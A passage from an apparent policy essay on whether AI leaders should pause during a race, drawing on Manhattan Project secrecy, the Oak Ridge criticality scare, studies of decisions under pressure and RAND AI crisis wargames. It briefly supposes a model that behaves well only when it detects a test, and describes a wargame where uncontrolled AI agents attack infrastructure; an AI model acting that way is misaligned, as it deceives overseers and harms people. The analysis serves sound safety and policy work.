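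Roussel and colleagues built a later model that includes both kinds of dilemma. Two states each choose either to race, which carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, or to pause, which carries none. Each state's best choice depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, how bad losing control would be and how uncertain the technology is. When losing control would be bad enough, pausing is best for each state whatever the other does. When it would be less bad, the outcome may depend on trust, or both may race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. In the remaining case, which the paper calls "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the state behind races to overtake it. A pause is easier to sustain when victory would be less decisive, or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

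Subversion is the case closest to Aschenbrenner's example, and stolen weights make it worse by shrinking the gap. The model overstates the case for pausing, though, because it assumes that a pause removes the risk completely, which nobody expects three months to do. The paper also argues that governments are coming to see the risk as greater, citing expert statements and polls, including one in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call for a ban. Polls of Americans are weak evidence of how leaders in Beijing weigh the danger, and the paper accepts that there is only limited room for a pause at present.

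### The waiting rules of 2026

In his January memorandum for the Department of War, Hegseth settles the trade-off between speed and alignment in advance. He ranks slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" and tells officials to approach such trade-offs "as if we were at war". The rule covers putting existing AI models into military use, not training a superintelligence. It may be right for many of those uses, since officials can withdraw an office assistant that makes mistakes. But it also covers AI agents that help plan battles, and the memorandum gives no level of risk at which officials should wait.

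Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI development but not stop it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that developers can make it safe. In the terms of the toy model, he has a fairly high v and thinks careful work can bring r down quickly. He proposes legislation with a "waiting period", initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A government agency could extend the period.

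The proposal is meant to give people time to examine each model during an intelligence explosion. A law would also solve part of Aschenbrenner's coordination problem, because if every American company has to wait, only foreign developers gain an advantage. The wait need not conflict with the Pentagon's demand for new models within 30 days, because the 30 days start when a model is publicly released.

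Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for this purpose. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models' capabilities to work such as alignment. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the delay could last longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January.

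The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026) reports the estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. All of them are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | What has to wait | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed law, 60 to 90 days | Using a much stronger model to improve later ones | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later; automation of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later |
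| Anthropic's 14-day rule, if it lasts throughout the acceleration | The same | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks later |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Pretraining of its next model | Dangerous capabilities 2 to 3 days later |

Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low, but it is still far below six weeks. The delay holds up one training run while the company's other research continues, so the run that starts in January can use the results. The estimate for the proposed law generously assumes that the law would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

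Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland is right, the delay shortens Anthropic's lead by much less than that suggests. It would then do little to slow AI down, but it could improve safety with little loss of lead if the extra work is any good. Suppose the delay raises the rival's chance of finishing first only from 10 to 10.5 per cent. Even a leader who sets v at 1 should then accept the delay if the work cuts r from 10 to just under 9.5 per cent. Most of that reduction would have to come from the 100 staff and the stricter standard, because the world gains only a few days to prepare.

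Outsiders may also find it hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic, such as METR, might be able to answer that.

A fixed wait of sixty days ends whether the tests look good or bad, so a developer could do very little during it. If a developer instead waits until it is satisfied, it must decide what counts as satisfactory while its competitors catch up. Johnson reports that Amodei would rather block models that lack matching safeguards than limit the computing power companies use for AI research, because blocking those models rewards companies for making their technology safer. Lifland prefers the limit on computing power, because he thinks the science of assessing risk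 is too immature for anyone to avoid contested judgements about which models are safe enough. He would still rather have the government make those judgements than the companies.

They disagree more deeply about how fast r falls with time. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and says little about needing China's cooperation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a largely critical reply, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. But he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead.

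If Lifland is right, three months of work might cut r from 10 per cent to 9.8. In the original example, waiting alone would then be worse than going ahead, and only a delay shared with the rival could be long enough to help. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would want American developers to resume as slowly as they could without losing.

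## What secrecy protects and what it hides

A programme that stops to check its work keeps its lead only if rivals cannot copy what it has already done. To prevent copying, the Manhattan Project relied on compartmentalisation, giving each person only the secret information their task required. This hid the project from Congress and from most of the people working on it, but not from the Soviet Union. It also left workers at Oak Ridge handling uranium without knowing what could start a chain reaction.

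### Need to know

Scientists imposed the first secrecy on themselves. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, talked Fermi out of publishing his finding that graphite would work in a reactor. In April 1940 the National Research Council set up a committee that got most American scientists to hold back sensitive papers on fission, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

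The Army later applied the idea to nearly everything. Employees could have only the classified information they needed for their work. They worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. Engineers divided up blueprints so that each person saw as little of a plant as possible, and managers split orders for raw materials among several suppliers to disguise what the materials were for. Workers at the electromagnetic plant got a plausible but false account of what they were making.

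The main sites were remote and far apart, and nobody could travel between them without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). Army censors checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. In June 1943 the government asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium or a list of related terms. Groves agreed reluctantly, because every editor would learn from the request that the government was interested in the subject. The list included decoys such as yttrium to disguise its purpose, according to extracts from his memoir in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025).

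The Army kept the project secret to avoid prompting Germany to speed up its own work, to prevent spying and sabotage, and to take the enemy by surprise. Groves also thought that compartments made people work better. He wrote that they made his staff "stick to their knitting" and made it clear that the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy anyone's curiosity.

Los Alamos was a partial exception. The lack of a single site had seriously hampered early work on bomb design, according to the laboratory's official history, quoted in *Los Alamos Science* (1983). The new laboratory brought the designers together behind one fence, but Groves wanted work inside it compartmentalized too. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes a memo in which Oppenheimer sought a compromise between compartmentalization and the free exchange most scientists preferred.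 In practice, scientists with the highest clearance could attend weekly talks on the project's main problems.

Contact with other sites stayed limited. Under an agreement of June 1943, Los Alamos and the Chicago laboratory could exchange only information that would help the work at both. The agreement named who could take part and ruled out discussion of production reactors, weapons or timetables. For the most sensitive permitted subjects, Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader had to go to Chicago in person.

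Groves's claim about efficiency does not fit the experience of one Los Alamos computing group. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman recalls taking over a team of young soldiers who ran punched cards through IBM machines. They had finished three problems in nine months, and nobody had told them what the numbers meant. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, and the team then did nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. This was not the only change, since the team also had a new supervisor and learned to run several problems at once. But Feynman says the soldiers came up with better methods themselves once they knew the purpose of the work.

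Szilard told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier if compartments had not kept related ideas apart. Nobody can check that figure, and he was one of the system's fiercest critics. James Franck, who had led the group behind the Franck Report, thought the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but that it had exacted a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time. Szilard also wanted the project kept secret from outsiders, but with few restrictions on sharing information within it.

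### Who found out anyway

Soviet agents got through the secrecy around the American and British bomb programmes. According to Ord, the head of the Soviet programme noted in 1944 that the latest documents he had reviewed came to about 3,000 pages, and a postwar Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000. Ord reports that spying probably saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Much of that gain came from learning in March 1943 that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium for a bomb. Soviet physicists had wrongly concluded that a reactor needed enriched uranium. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough.

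Need-to-know rules could not stop Klaus Fuchs, one of the most valuable spies, because he was a physicist who needed the bomb's secrets to do his job. They also did not stop David Greenglass, an Army machinist who worked on the implosion bomb's explosive lenses and passed on details of them. Counterintelligence officers caught people leaking secrets at Berkeley and Chicago during the war, but learned of the spying at Los Alamos only after the war. Williams's *The Fuchs Case* recounts that Fuchs came under suspicion in 1949, when American codebreakers read old Soviet messages.

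The system may have worked better against Germany. American investigators found no Axis spying on the project, though Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, attributes this largely to weak Axis intelligence in the United States.

Aschenbrenner's main historical example of secrecy working is graphite. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded from a faulty measurement that graphite would not work in a reactor. Aschenbrenner argues in *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the Germans could not correct the mistake because Fermi had kept his own result secret. They turned instead to heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from one plant in Norway that the Allies sabotaged. Ord's account makes the example less convincing, because Soviet scientists had already published the correct result in 1940 in the *Physical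 Review*, a leading physics journal. Apparently nobody in Germany noticed, though a paper by Fermi would have been harder to miss.

Secrecy can also give information away. In 1940, as Ord recounts, well-known scientists' names began to disappear from the physics and chemistry journals, and the Soviets concluded that the Americans were trying to build a bomb. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history meant to make clear what scientists could and could not discuss. The first version mentioned reactor poisoning, in which by-products of the reaction absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials had meant to leave this out, so they cut the sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and learned from the cut that the problem was important.

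One of the most valuable secrets was that a bomb was possible. Governments had hesitated to pay for one because nobody knew whether building it would take years or decades. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that it could be done in years, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. A frontier developer reveals the same kind of secret whenever it shows that a model can do something new.

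At home, secrecy made it easier to keep quiet about problems. Groves saw no reason to tell one of his superiors that his engineers could not get the barriers for gaseous diffusion to work. He says in *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, from Voices of the Manhattan Project, that nobody in that superior's position should have let him go "freewheeling". Compton approved the first reactor, under the stands of a Chicago football field, although he knew that a runaway reaction there would be a disaster. He decided not to tell the university's president, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

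### The green water at Oak Ridge

Secrecy could also leave the people most exposed to a danger unaware of it. The clearest case comes from Feynman's memoir. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster* places it at Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, in 1944.

Y-12, at Oak Ridge, was producing its first tiny amounts of enriched uranium, and its staff were practising the chemistry they would use to purify larger amounts. The senior people knew they were separating uranium, but not how the bomb would work. Those below them did not know what the work was for. Oak Ridge kept making mistakes in measuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained, despite repeated instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see the work himself. The Army objected because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place,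 but he eventually went.

At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling along a tank of green water, a solution of uranium nitrate. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and they said they would. He then asked whether it would explode, which had not occurred to them.

The Army had considered the danger, but only for dry material. It knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed, about 20 kilograms as Feynman remembered it, and that the plant would never hold that much. But when a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases fast neutrons, and many escape without splitting another nucleus. Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235. A solution can therefore start a chain reaction with less than a tenth as much uranium, and perhaps only a hundredth, by Feynman's account. The reaction would not explode like a bomb, but its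 radiation could kill people nearby.

Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the whole Oak Ridge plant and note where uranium would collect. Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely be in one place, one group for uranium in solution and Feynman's for dry powder in boxes. Feynman then flew to Oak Ridge with the results and found that things were worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed large numbers of boxes in one room but not the boxes in the room on the other side of the wall, and neutrons can pass through walls.

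An officer told Feynman to give the staff safety rules but not to explain how neutrons work. Feynman answered that people could not follow the rules without understanding them. Oppenheimer had given him a sentence to use if the right technical people were missing from the meeting, and Feynman used it for this dispute instead. He said Los Alamos could not "accept the responsibility for the safety of the Oak Ridge plant" unless the staff there knew how the process worked. The colonel in charge thought about it for five minutes and let him explain.

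The simple remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to keep the boxes further apart. The explanation was useful beyond these remedies, because a worker who knew only the limit on boxes per room would have had no reason to worry about the room next door. The plant's engineers set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the equipment.

When Feynman came back some months later to check the new design, the engineers told him that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. He could not read the blueprint, so he pointed at a symbol that might have been a valve and asked what would happen if it stuck. They traced the pipes and found that he had pointed to a flaw.

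Feynman told this story long afterwards and partly for laughs, and he probably exaggerated in saying that the plant would have blown up. Not everyone at Oak Ridge was equally ignorant, since the designers of the gaseous diffusion plant seem to have allowed for the danger early on. Explaining the physics also did not end the danger. In June 1958 someone at Y-12 added wash water to a uranium nitrate solution and started a chain reaction with only 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235, according to *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970*. That is an eighth of the amount Feynman remembered the Army worrying about.

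### Stealing a model and stealing an idea

An AI programme has to protect both the weights of its models and its ideas about how to train them. A thief who copies a model's weights can use the model at once. Training ideas are small enough for one person to remember, and they help with every later model. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought protecting the ideas was more urgent, because stolen copies of the models of that time would soon be out of date. His greatest fear was that, just before an intelligence explosion, someone would steal the weights of a model able to do AI research.

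Model weights and research ideas need different protection. A company can keep weights on a few well-guarded computers and let researchers use a model without being able to copy it. Compartments add little to the protection of weights, but they can limit how many people know an idea. Aschenbrenner estimated that only dozens of people at a company needed the details of any given breakthrough, while thousands across the companies had access to the most important ones. He thinks such secrets can be protected, and gives the example of trading firms whose employees could reveal the firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation but rarely do.

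Resisting a determined state would demand much more of staff. Under the measures that *Situational Awareness* lists, researchers would work in sealed rooms designed for secret material. They would face intensive vetting, regular integrity tests and constant monitoring, and they would have less freedom to leave. Running any code would require approval from more than one person. All data centres, including those that run finished models, would be disconnected from outside networks. A company that sells its models over the internet would have to separate its best models from its products to meet that last condition.

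The frontier developers were far from this in 2024, according to *Lock Down the Labs*. Google DeepMind perhaps had the best security of them, but it rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. Aschenbrenner thought a company would need level 3 to keep out a country like North Korea, and level 4 to have any chance against the most capable states.

That year the US Attorney General announced the arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google. The method described in the indictment, which Aschenbrenner quotes, was simple. The accused copied source files into the Notes app on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a separate account, and Google did not notice straight away.

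Guarding the weights would not have stopped this, because the files were source code. This is also only a publicly known case, and a competent intelligence service would try hard to avoid publicity. Weight security was still a concern in November 2026, when Anthropic cited it as one reason for delaying its next training run.

*Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that security strong enough to stop a state would greatly slow safety research, along with everything else. Chinese-made hardware components could also allow surveillance or sabotage, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that moving those supply chains to the United States would take years.

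Aschenbrenner replies to complaints that security slows progress by saying that keeping 90 per cent of the pace is better than having everything stolen. Whether he is right depends on how fast the rival could progress without copying. For example, a programme that needs 20 months at full speed will finish two months ahead of a rival that can copy each of its ideas after two months. If tight security cuts the programme's speed by a tenth but raises the copying delay to 12 months, the programme will need about 22 months. Its lead grows to 12 months if the rival would need 36 months without copying. If the rival would need only 24, the lead shrinks slightly, to less than two months, because the rival can get there without stealing anything. DeepSeek's R1 suggests that the second case is plausible.

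### What should cross the walls

An AI programme could repeat the Oak Ridge mistake. One team might discover that its model behaves well only when it detects a test. A second team that hasn't heard about this might rely on the same kind of test and give its own model more freedom.

Findings like this should reach every team that could make the same mistake. So should reports of accidents, near misses and failed monitoring, with enough explanation for people to recognise the problem in a different form. The first team can usually keep the details of how it trained its model secret. For some findings, it is harder to decide what to share. A training method that makes a model follow instructions better may also make it more capable, and an exact description of how to get past a safeguard helps anyone who wants to do that.

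For those cases, the agreement between Chicago and Los Alamos is a useful model because it named the people and subjects involved. But it allowed only exchanges that would help both sites, and a warning about neutrons in water would have helped Oak Ridge but not Los Alamos. A better test would be whether people could cause serious harm because they lacked the information.

People also cannot ask for a warning if they do not know it exists. Oak Ridge got its warning because Segrè had gone there for another reason. In December 1942 Compton had suggested increasing the number of "responsible persons who are free of compartmentalization". An AI programme could exempt a few safety staff from compartmentalization and have them visit every team, though each would then be an especially valuable target for a spy.

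After the war, Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, replaced many of Bletchley Park's internal compartments with careful vetting, according to the blogger siginthistorian (2022). Staff could share what they knew more freely, although not everyone had access to everything. But vetting misses people such as John Cairncross, who passed decoded messages from Britain's codebreakers to Moscow and could have taken more from an organisation with fewer compartments. Compartments can also fail, since Fuchs took some of the Manhattan Project's most valuable secrets despite them. For AI, the case for strict limits on sharing seems strongest for weights and training methods, which a thief would most want, and weakest for warnings about hazards.

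Sharing with a rival is harder to justify, but a rival's mistake about alignment could harm everyone, whereas the Allies gained if Fermi's silence kept Germany from building a working reactor. In the toy model of the delay, sharing a safety finding might reduce s, the chance that the rival's system causes a catastrophe if the rival wins, from 15 to 10 per cent. If sharing does not speed up the rival, it is better than secrecy whenever a safe victory by the rival would be less bad than a catastrophe. If it also raises the rival's chance of finishing first from 10 to 11 per cent, it is better only when v, the badness of that safe victory relative to a catastrophe, is below about 0.36. On these numbers, even leaders who strongly fear a rival's victory should tell it that a common safety test does not work, but many of them would keep back a method that makes models both safer and more capable.

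## How time pressure, fatigue and threat change judgement

Leaders who hear every warning and have good intelligence about a rival can still decide badly because they are rushed, exhausted or afraid, and the leaders in Aschenbrenner's example would probably be all three.

The quality of a decision means how sound the process was, given what the people making it knew or could have found out in time. The result also depends on luck. In the original example of the toy model, the chance of a catastrophe from either side's system is about 10 per cent if the leaders go ahead and 8 per cent if they wait. A catastrophe is unlikely either way, so avoiding one is hardly any evidence that they chose well. People still judge decisions by their results. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated a doctor's decision to operate as worse if they heard that the patient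 had died, even though the doctor had known the same things beforehand. If a programme takes a gamble and avoids disaster, the people in it will probably trust its leaders more the next time.

### Rushed decisions

According to the laboratory research reviewed in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016), people who are short of time adapt in two main ways. They work faster, or they filter, attending only to the information they think most important. Filtering works well if they are right about what is important. In Aschenbrenner's example, a report of stolen weights is alarming and easy to grasp, so rushed leaders might focus on it and neglect the ambiguous alignment measurements.

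Merely feeling short of time can have a similar effect. In experiments with 162 students, Mann and Tan (1993), in *The Hassled Decision Maker*, found that those under time pressure considered fewer objectives, alternatives and consequences. DeDonno and Demaree (2008), in *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, had 163 students play a card game with four decks. Two decks offered large wins but even larger losses, and the other two offered smaller wins but an overall profit. Everyone had two seconds to choose each of 100 cards. Before the game, the researchers told one group that this was usually enough time to learn it, and the other that it usually was not. The first group took about 61 cards from the profitable decks and the second about 55, and the effect did not wear off during the game. An exaggerated report of a rival's progress could therefore harm judgement even if nobody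 shortens a deadline.

Time pressure may also lead people to skip tests. Letmathe and Noll (2021) ran three experiments in which people could buy information before deciding. They bought less when time was short, though not under every payment scheme.

Students playing for small stakes are a poor substitute for commanders, but the one study here of senior officers found similar effects. *The Effects of Time Pressure and Completeness of Information on Decision Making* (Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella, 1998) analysed 74 sessions in which 29 Israeli Air Force commanders directed a simulated air defence. Time pressure usually, but not always, made them perform worse. Complete information usually helped, but mid-level field commanders got no benefit from it when they were rushed, so giving hurried people more data may not improve their decisions.

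Some pressure is useful, and the Uranium Committee of 1939 had too little of it. Maule and Summers cite studies in which pressure got people to start on things they had been putting off and made them less sensitive to trivial changes in how a problem was worded.

In October 1962 President Kennedy had six days between learning of Soviet missiles in Cuba and announcing a blockade, because the Soviet Union did not know he had found them. Several of his advisers wanted an air strike at first, and Kennedy said afterwards that if they had needed to act within 24 hours they would probably have chosen less prudently. He was judging his own success, but his account suggests that secrecy can give a programme time to think about a discovery before acting on it, which is a separate benefit from protecting technology.

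### Thirty-six hours awake

Sleep loss harms some kinds of thinking more than others. *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making* (Harrison and Horne, 2000), a review for managers, doctors and military commanders, found that people who had missed a night's sleep could still do logical, rule-based tasks well if the tasks interested them. They did much worse when they had to revise a plan, deal with something unexpected, ignore distractions or explain things clearly to others.

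In one experiment, participants ran a company in a realistic marketing game that became harder as the market filled up. Rested players did well, but those who had been awake for 36 hours kept repeating decisions that had worked earlier and ended up insolvent or close to it. They still did as well as ever on a test of understanding and reasoning about complex written material, so their difficulty was in using the facts to change course.

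In another of their experiments, sleep-deprived people played a version of the same card game with good and bad decks, and kept choosing the high-risk decks despite heavy losses. Harrison and Horne also describe a military exercise of up to 80 hours. After about 36 hours, soldiers began to lose track of critical tasks and failed to update their maps with new information.

Tired people may not notice that they are performing worse. In a memory test, sleep-deprived participants were more confident than rested ones about uncertain answers. A large dose of caffeine did little to improve their performance or their ability to judge it.

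Several of the most relevant experiments are laboratory games run by Harrison and Horne themselves. Ferguson describes a later experiment at Washington State University that also found that sleep-deprived people struggled to adapt to the unexpected. A more recent review, *The impact of sleep loss on decision making*, criticises the field for relying on overall scores, which can hide which mental process has failed. The general pattern is still worrying for Aschenbrenner's leaders, because news of stolen weights would require them to reconsider their plan, and an exhausted leader might instead carry on with it and argue for it fluently.

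### Threat and the wish to agree

Threats change how organisations behave, as well as individuals. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that under serious threat, people take in less information, from fewer sources, and control moves upwards to fewer people. Together these effects push the organisation towards whatever it already does best, which may help against a familiar threat but is dangerous against a new one. A frontier developer's most practised response to a rival is to train a more capable model, so it might do that even when the threat came from its own models.

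Staw and colleagues assembled this theory from earlier research and did not test it with new data. Over forty years later, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) still called for research on which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions. *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat* (Laycock, 2025) describes the findings on individuals as mixed, probably in part because many experiments used threats unrelated to the decision. The theory is plausible, but it does not predict how large the effect would be in an AI programme.

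Members of a small, close group can care so much about agreeing that they stop examining the plan. The psychologist Irving Janis called this "groupthink". His best-known case was the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, opposed the plan in private memos but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for not speaking up.

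Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s how strong the pressure to agree can be, even among strangers. He asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants gave that wrong answer too about 37 per cent of the time, although people answering alone almost never made a mistake. When one actor gave the right answer, errors fell to about a quarter of that rate.

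*Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), a quantitative study of Janis's theory, identified five conditions that preceded poor handling of information in Cold War crises: the leader had no habit of being impartial, the group had no methodical procedures, it overestimated itself, it was closed-minded, and its members felt pressure to agree. A few hundred vetted researchers at a secure site, convinced that only they can prevent their country's defeat, would be prone to the last three. Their leaders could address the first two before any crisis began.

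### Good process and good results in real crises

All this matters only if a better process leads to better results. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tested that idea on 19 crises that American presidents faced between 1945 and 1975. They checked accounts of each one for seven faults:

- overlooking alternatives
- overlooking objectives
- failing to examine the risks of the preferred choice
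- searching poorly for information
- interpreting information in a biased way
- failing to reconsider rejected options
- making no detailed plan for carrying out the decision or for things going wrong

Outside experts rated the results. Crises with more of these faults tended to turn out worse for American interests and to increase international conflict.

David Welch, a specialist on the Cuban missile crisis, argued in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (Welch, 1989) that new evidence showed the study's sources on that crisis to be incomplete, and that this undermined both its conclusions and its criteria for judging decisions. The crisis was the best documented of the 19 cases, so the study's findings on the others were unlikely to be more reliable. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. In 1992 Americans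 learned that Soviet forces in Cuba had possessed short-range nuclear weapons, so an invasion could have been far more dangerous than Kennedy's advisers realised.

The study has two further weaknesses. Historians know how each crisis ended, and Baron and Hershey's result suggests that they will find more fault with the decision-making in those that ended badly. Some crises may also be easier than others, which would make both a careful process and a good outcome more likely.

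Later work partly answers the second objection. In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) examined 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 and had 21 foreign policy experts rate the outcomes. The group's structure and handling of information were related to the outcomes, while features of the situation mattered very little. If that is right, leaders have more influence over how well they decide in a crisis than laboratory studies of pressure might suggest. But Schafer and Crichlow still judged the process from case studies written afterwards, so hindsight may explain some of the connection.

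### When experienced people can trust their instincts

Some people decide well under severe pressure without a careful process. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied commanders of firefighting crews. Most commanders considered only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. The commander recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plausible action and imagined carrying it out. He did it if it seemed to work, and otherwise changed it or moved on to the next idea.

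Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career showing how often confident intuition is wrong. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The environment must offer reliable signs of what will happen, and people must have had a good chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, but experts making long-term political forecasts do not. In one large study, those experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

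How confident someone feels is a poor guide to how good their judgement is. People who have been lucky in an unpredictable environment may believe they are skilled. Experts may be very good at one task and poor at another that looks similar. Even an experienced fire commander may misjudge a skyscraper whose heat shielding has unexpected damage.

An AI programme would meet the conditions for some judgements but not for the most important ones.

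| Judgement | Reliable signs? | Quick and clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Is a technical fault spoiling this training run? | Mostly | Yes, often within days |
| Is someone breaking into the network? | For familiar methods | Sometimes, but a good spy may go unnoticed |
| How close is the rival? | Weak, and the rival may fake them | Perhaps years later |
| Is this model aligned? | They may change as models improve | Misleading if the model behaves well only in tests |
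| Is it safe to continue during an intelligence explosion? | Unknown | None, because it has never happened |

Misleading feedback may be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who was proud of his ability to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, did not wash his hands between patients, and infected them himself. A safety researcher whose predictions always come true in testing could gain the same false confidence if the models behave differently outside testing.

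Kahneman and Klein count warfare among the environments where people can develop skill, because better moves reliably improve the chance of success even though much remains uncertain. Good commanders learn from exercises, earlier campaigns and the current one. Nobody has been through an intelligence explosion, which weakens the comparison with war. An officer or chief executive with excellent instincts about other emergencies therefore has no particular reason to trust them in this one.

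### Playing through an AI crisis

Officials can at least get some practice. RAND has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. In the usual two-hour version, 10 to 16 people play the President's senior security advisers. They respond first to a crisis and then to a development that generally makes it worse.

RAND ran one scenario four times in 2025, with 50 players in all. In it, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players' response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If they blamed an AI system out of control, they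 needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could hardly prepare for a conflict with China while seeking its help. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

The players therefore wanted faster ways to trace an attack, and steps that would make sense whoever was behind it, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing for such emergencies. They said the United States had neither a plan for finding and shutting down infected systems nor the means to carry one out.

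In another scenario, which RAND ran six times, China has launched a $200 billion effort to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has built AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured aggressive action that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of the lead in exchange for an understanding with China. In the toy model's terms, the two groups disagreed about how bad a safe Chinese victory would be (v) and how dangerous their own system was (r). The first group would also have bypassed the procedures that might have caught a mistake in its estimate of either.

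*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one when they could have been responding. They depended on the developer's own account of the risks, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had failed. A government that ran the whole programme would find that admission even harder.

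Other exercises have also identified missing preparations. Players in a RAND scenario about biological threats wanted better early warning systems (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*). CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to prepare immediately for the most challenging cases. It came out of a full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

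Games like these are useful for finding a missing plan, an unclear responsibility or a disagreement that officials did not know they had. They are much weaker evidence of what a government would do. In the Los Angeles scenario, 33 of the 50 players were analysts and only 17 were current or former officials. The scenario's writers decided that an AI system was to blame and when the players would find out. No player had been awake for 36 hours or would have to live with the result. Four runs are also too few to show how often officials would choose to confront China. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players a quick way to trace the attack, which would come closer to testing whether that ability improves decisions.

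### Remedies

The best-known figures on rehearsal come from the Vietnam War. Early in the war, US Navy pilots shot down a little over two enemy aircraft for each one they lost in air combat. In 1969 the Navy opened the school known as Top Gun, where pilots fought instructors who flew like the enemy and then went over every mistake with them. When regular air combat resumed, the Navy's ratio rose to about 12 to one, while the Air Force, which had no such school yet, stayed at about two to one. There were few fights and the two services used different missiles, so training may not explain the whole difference.

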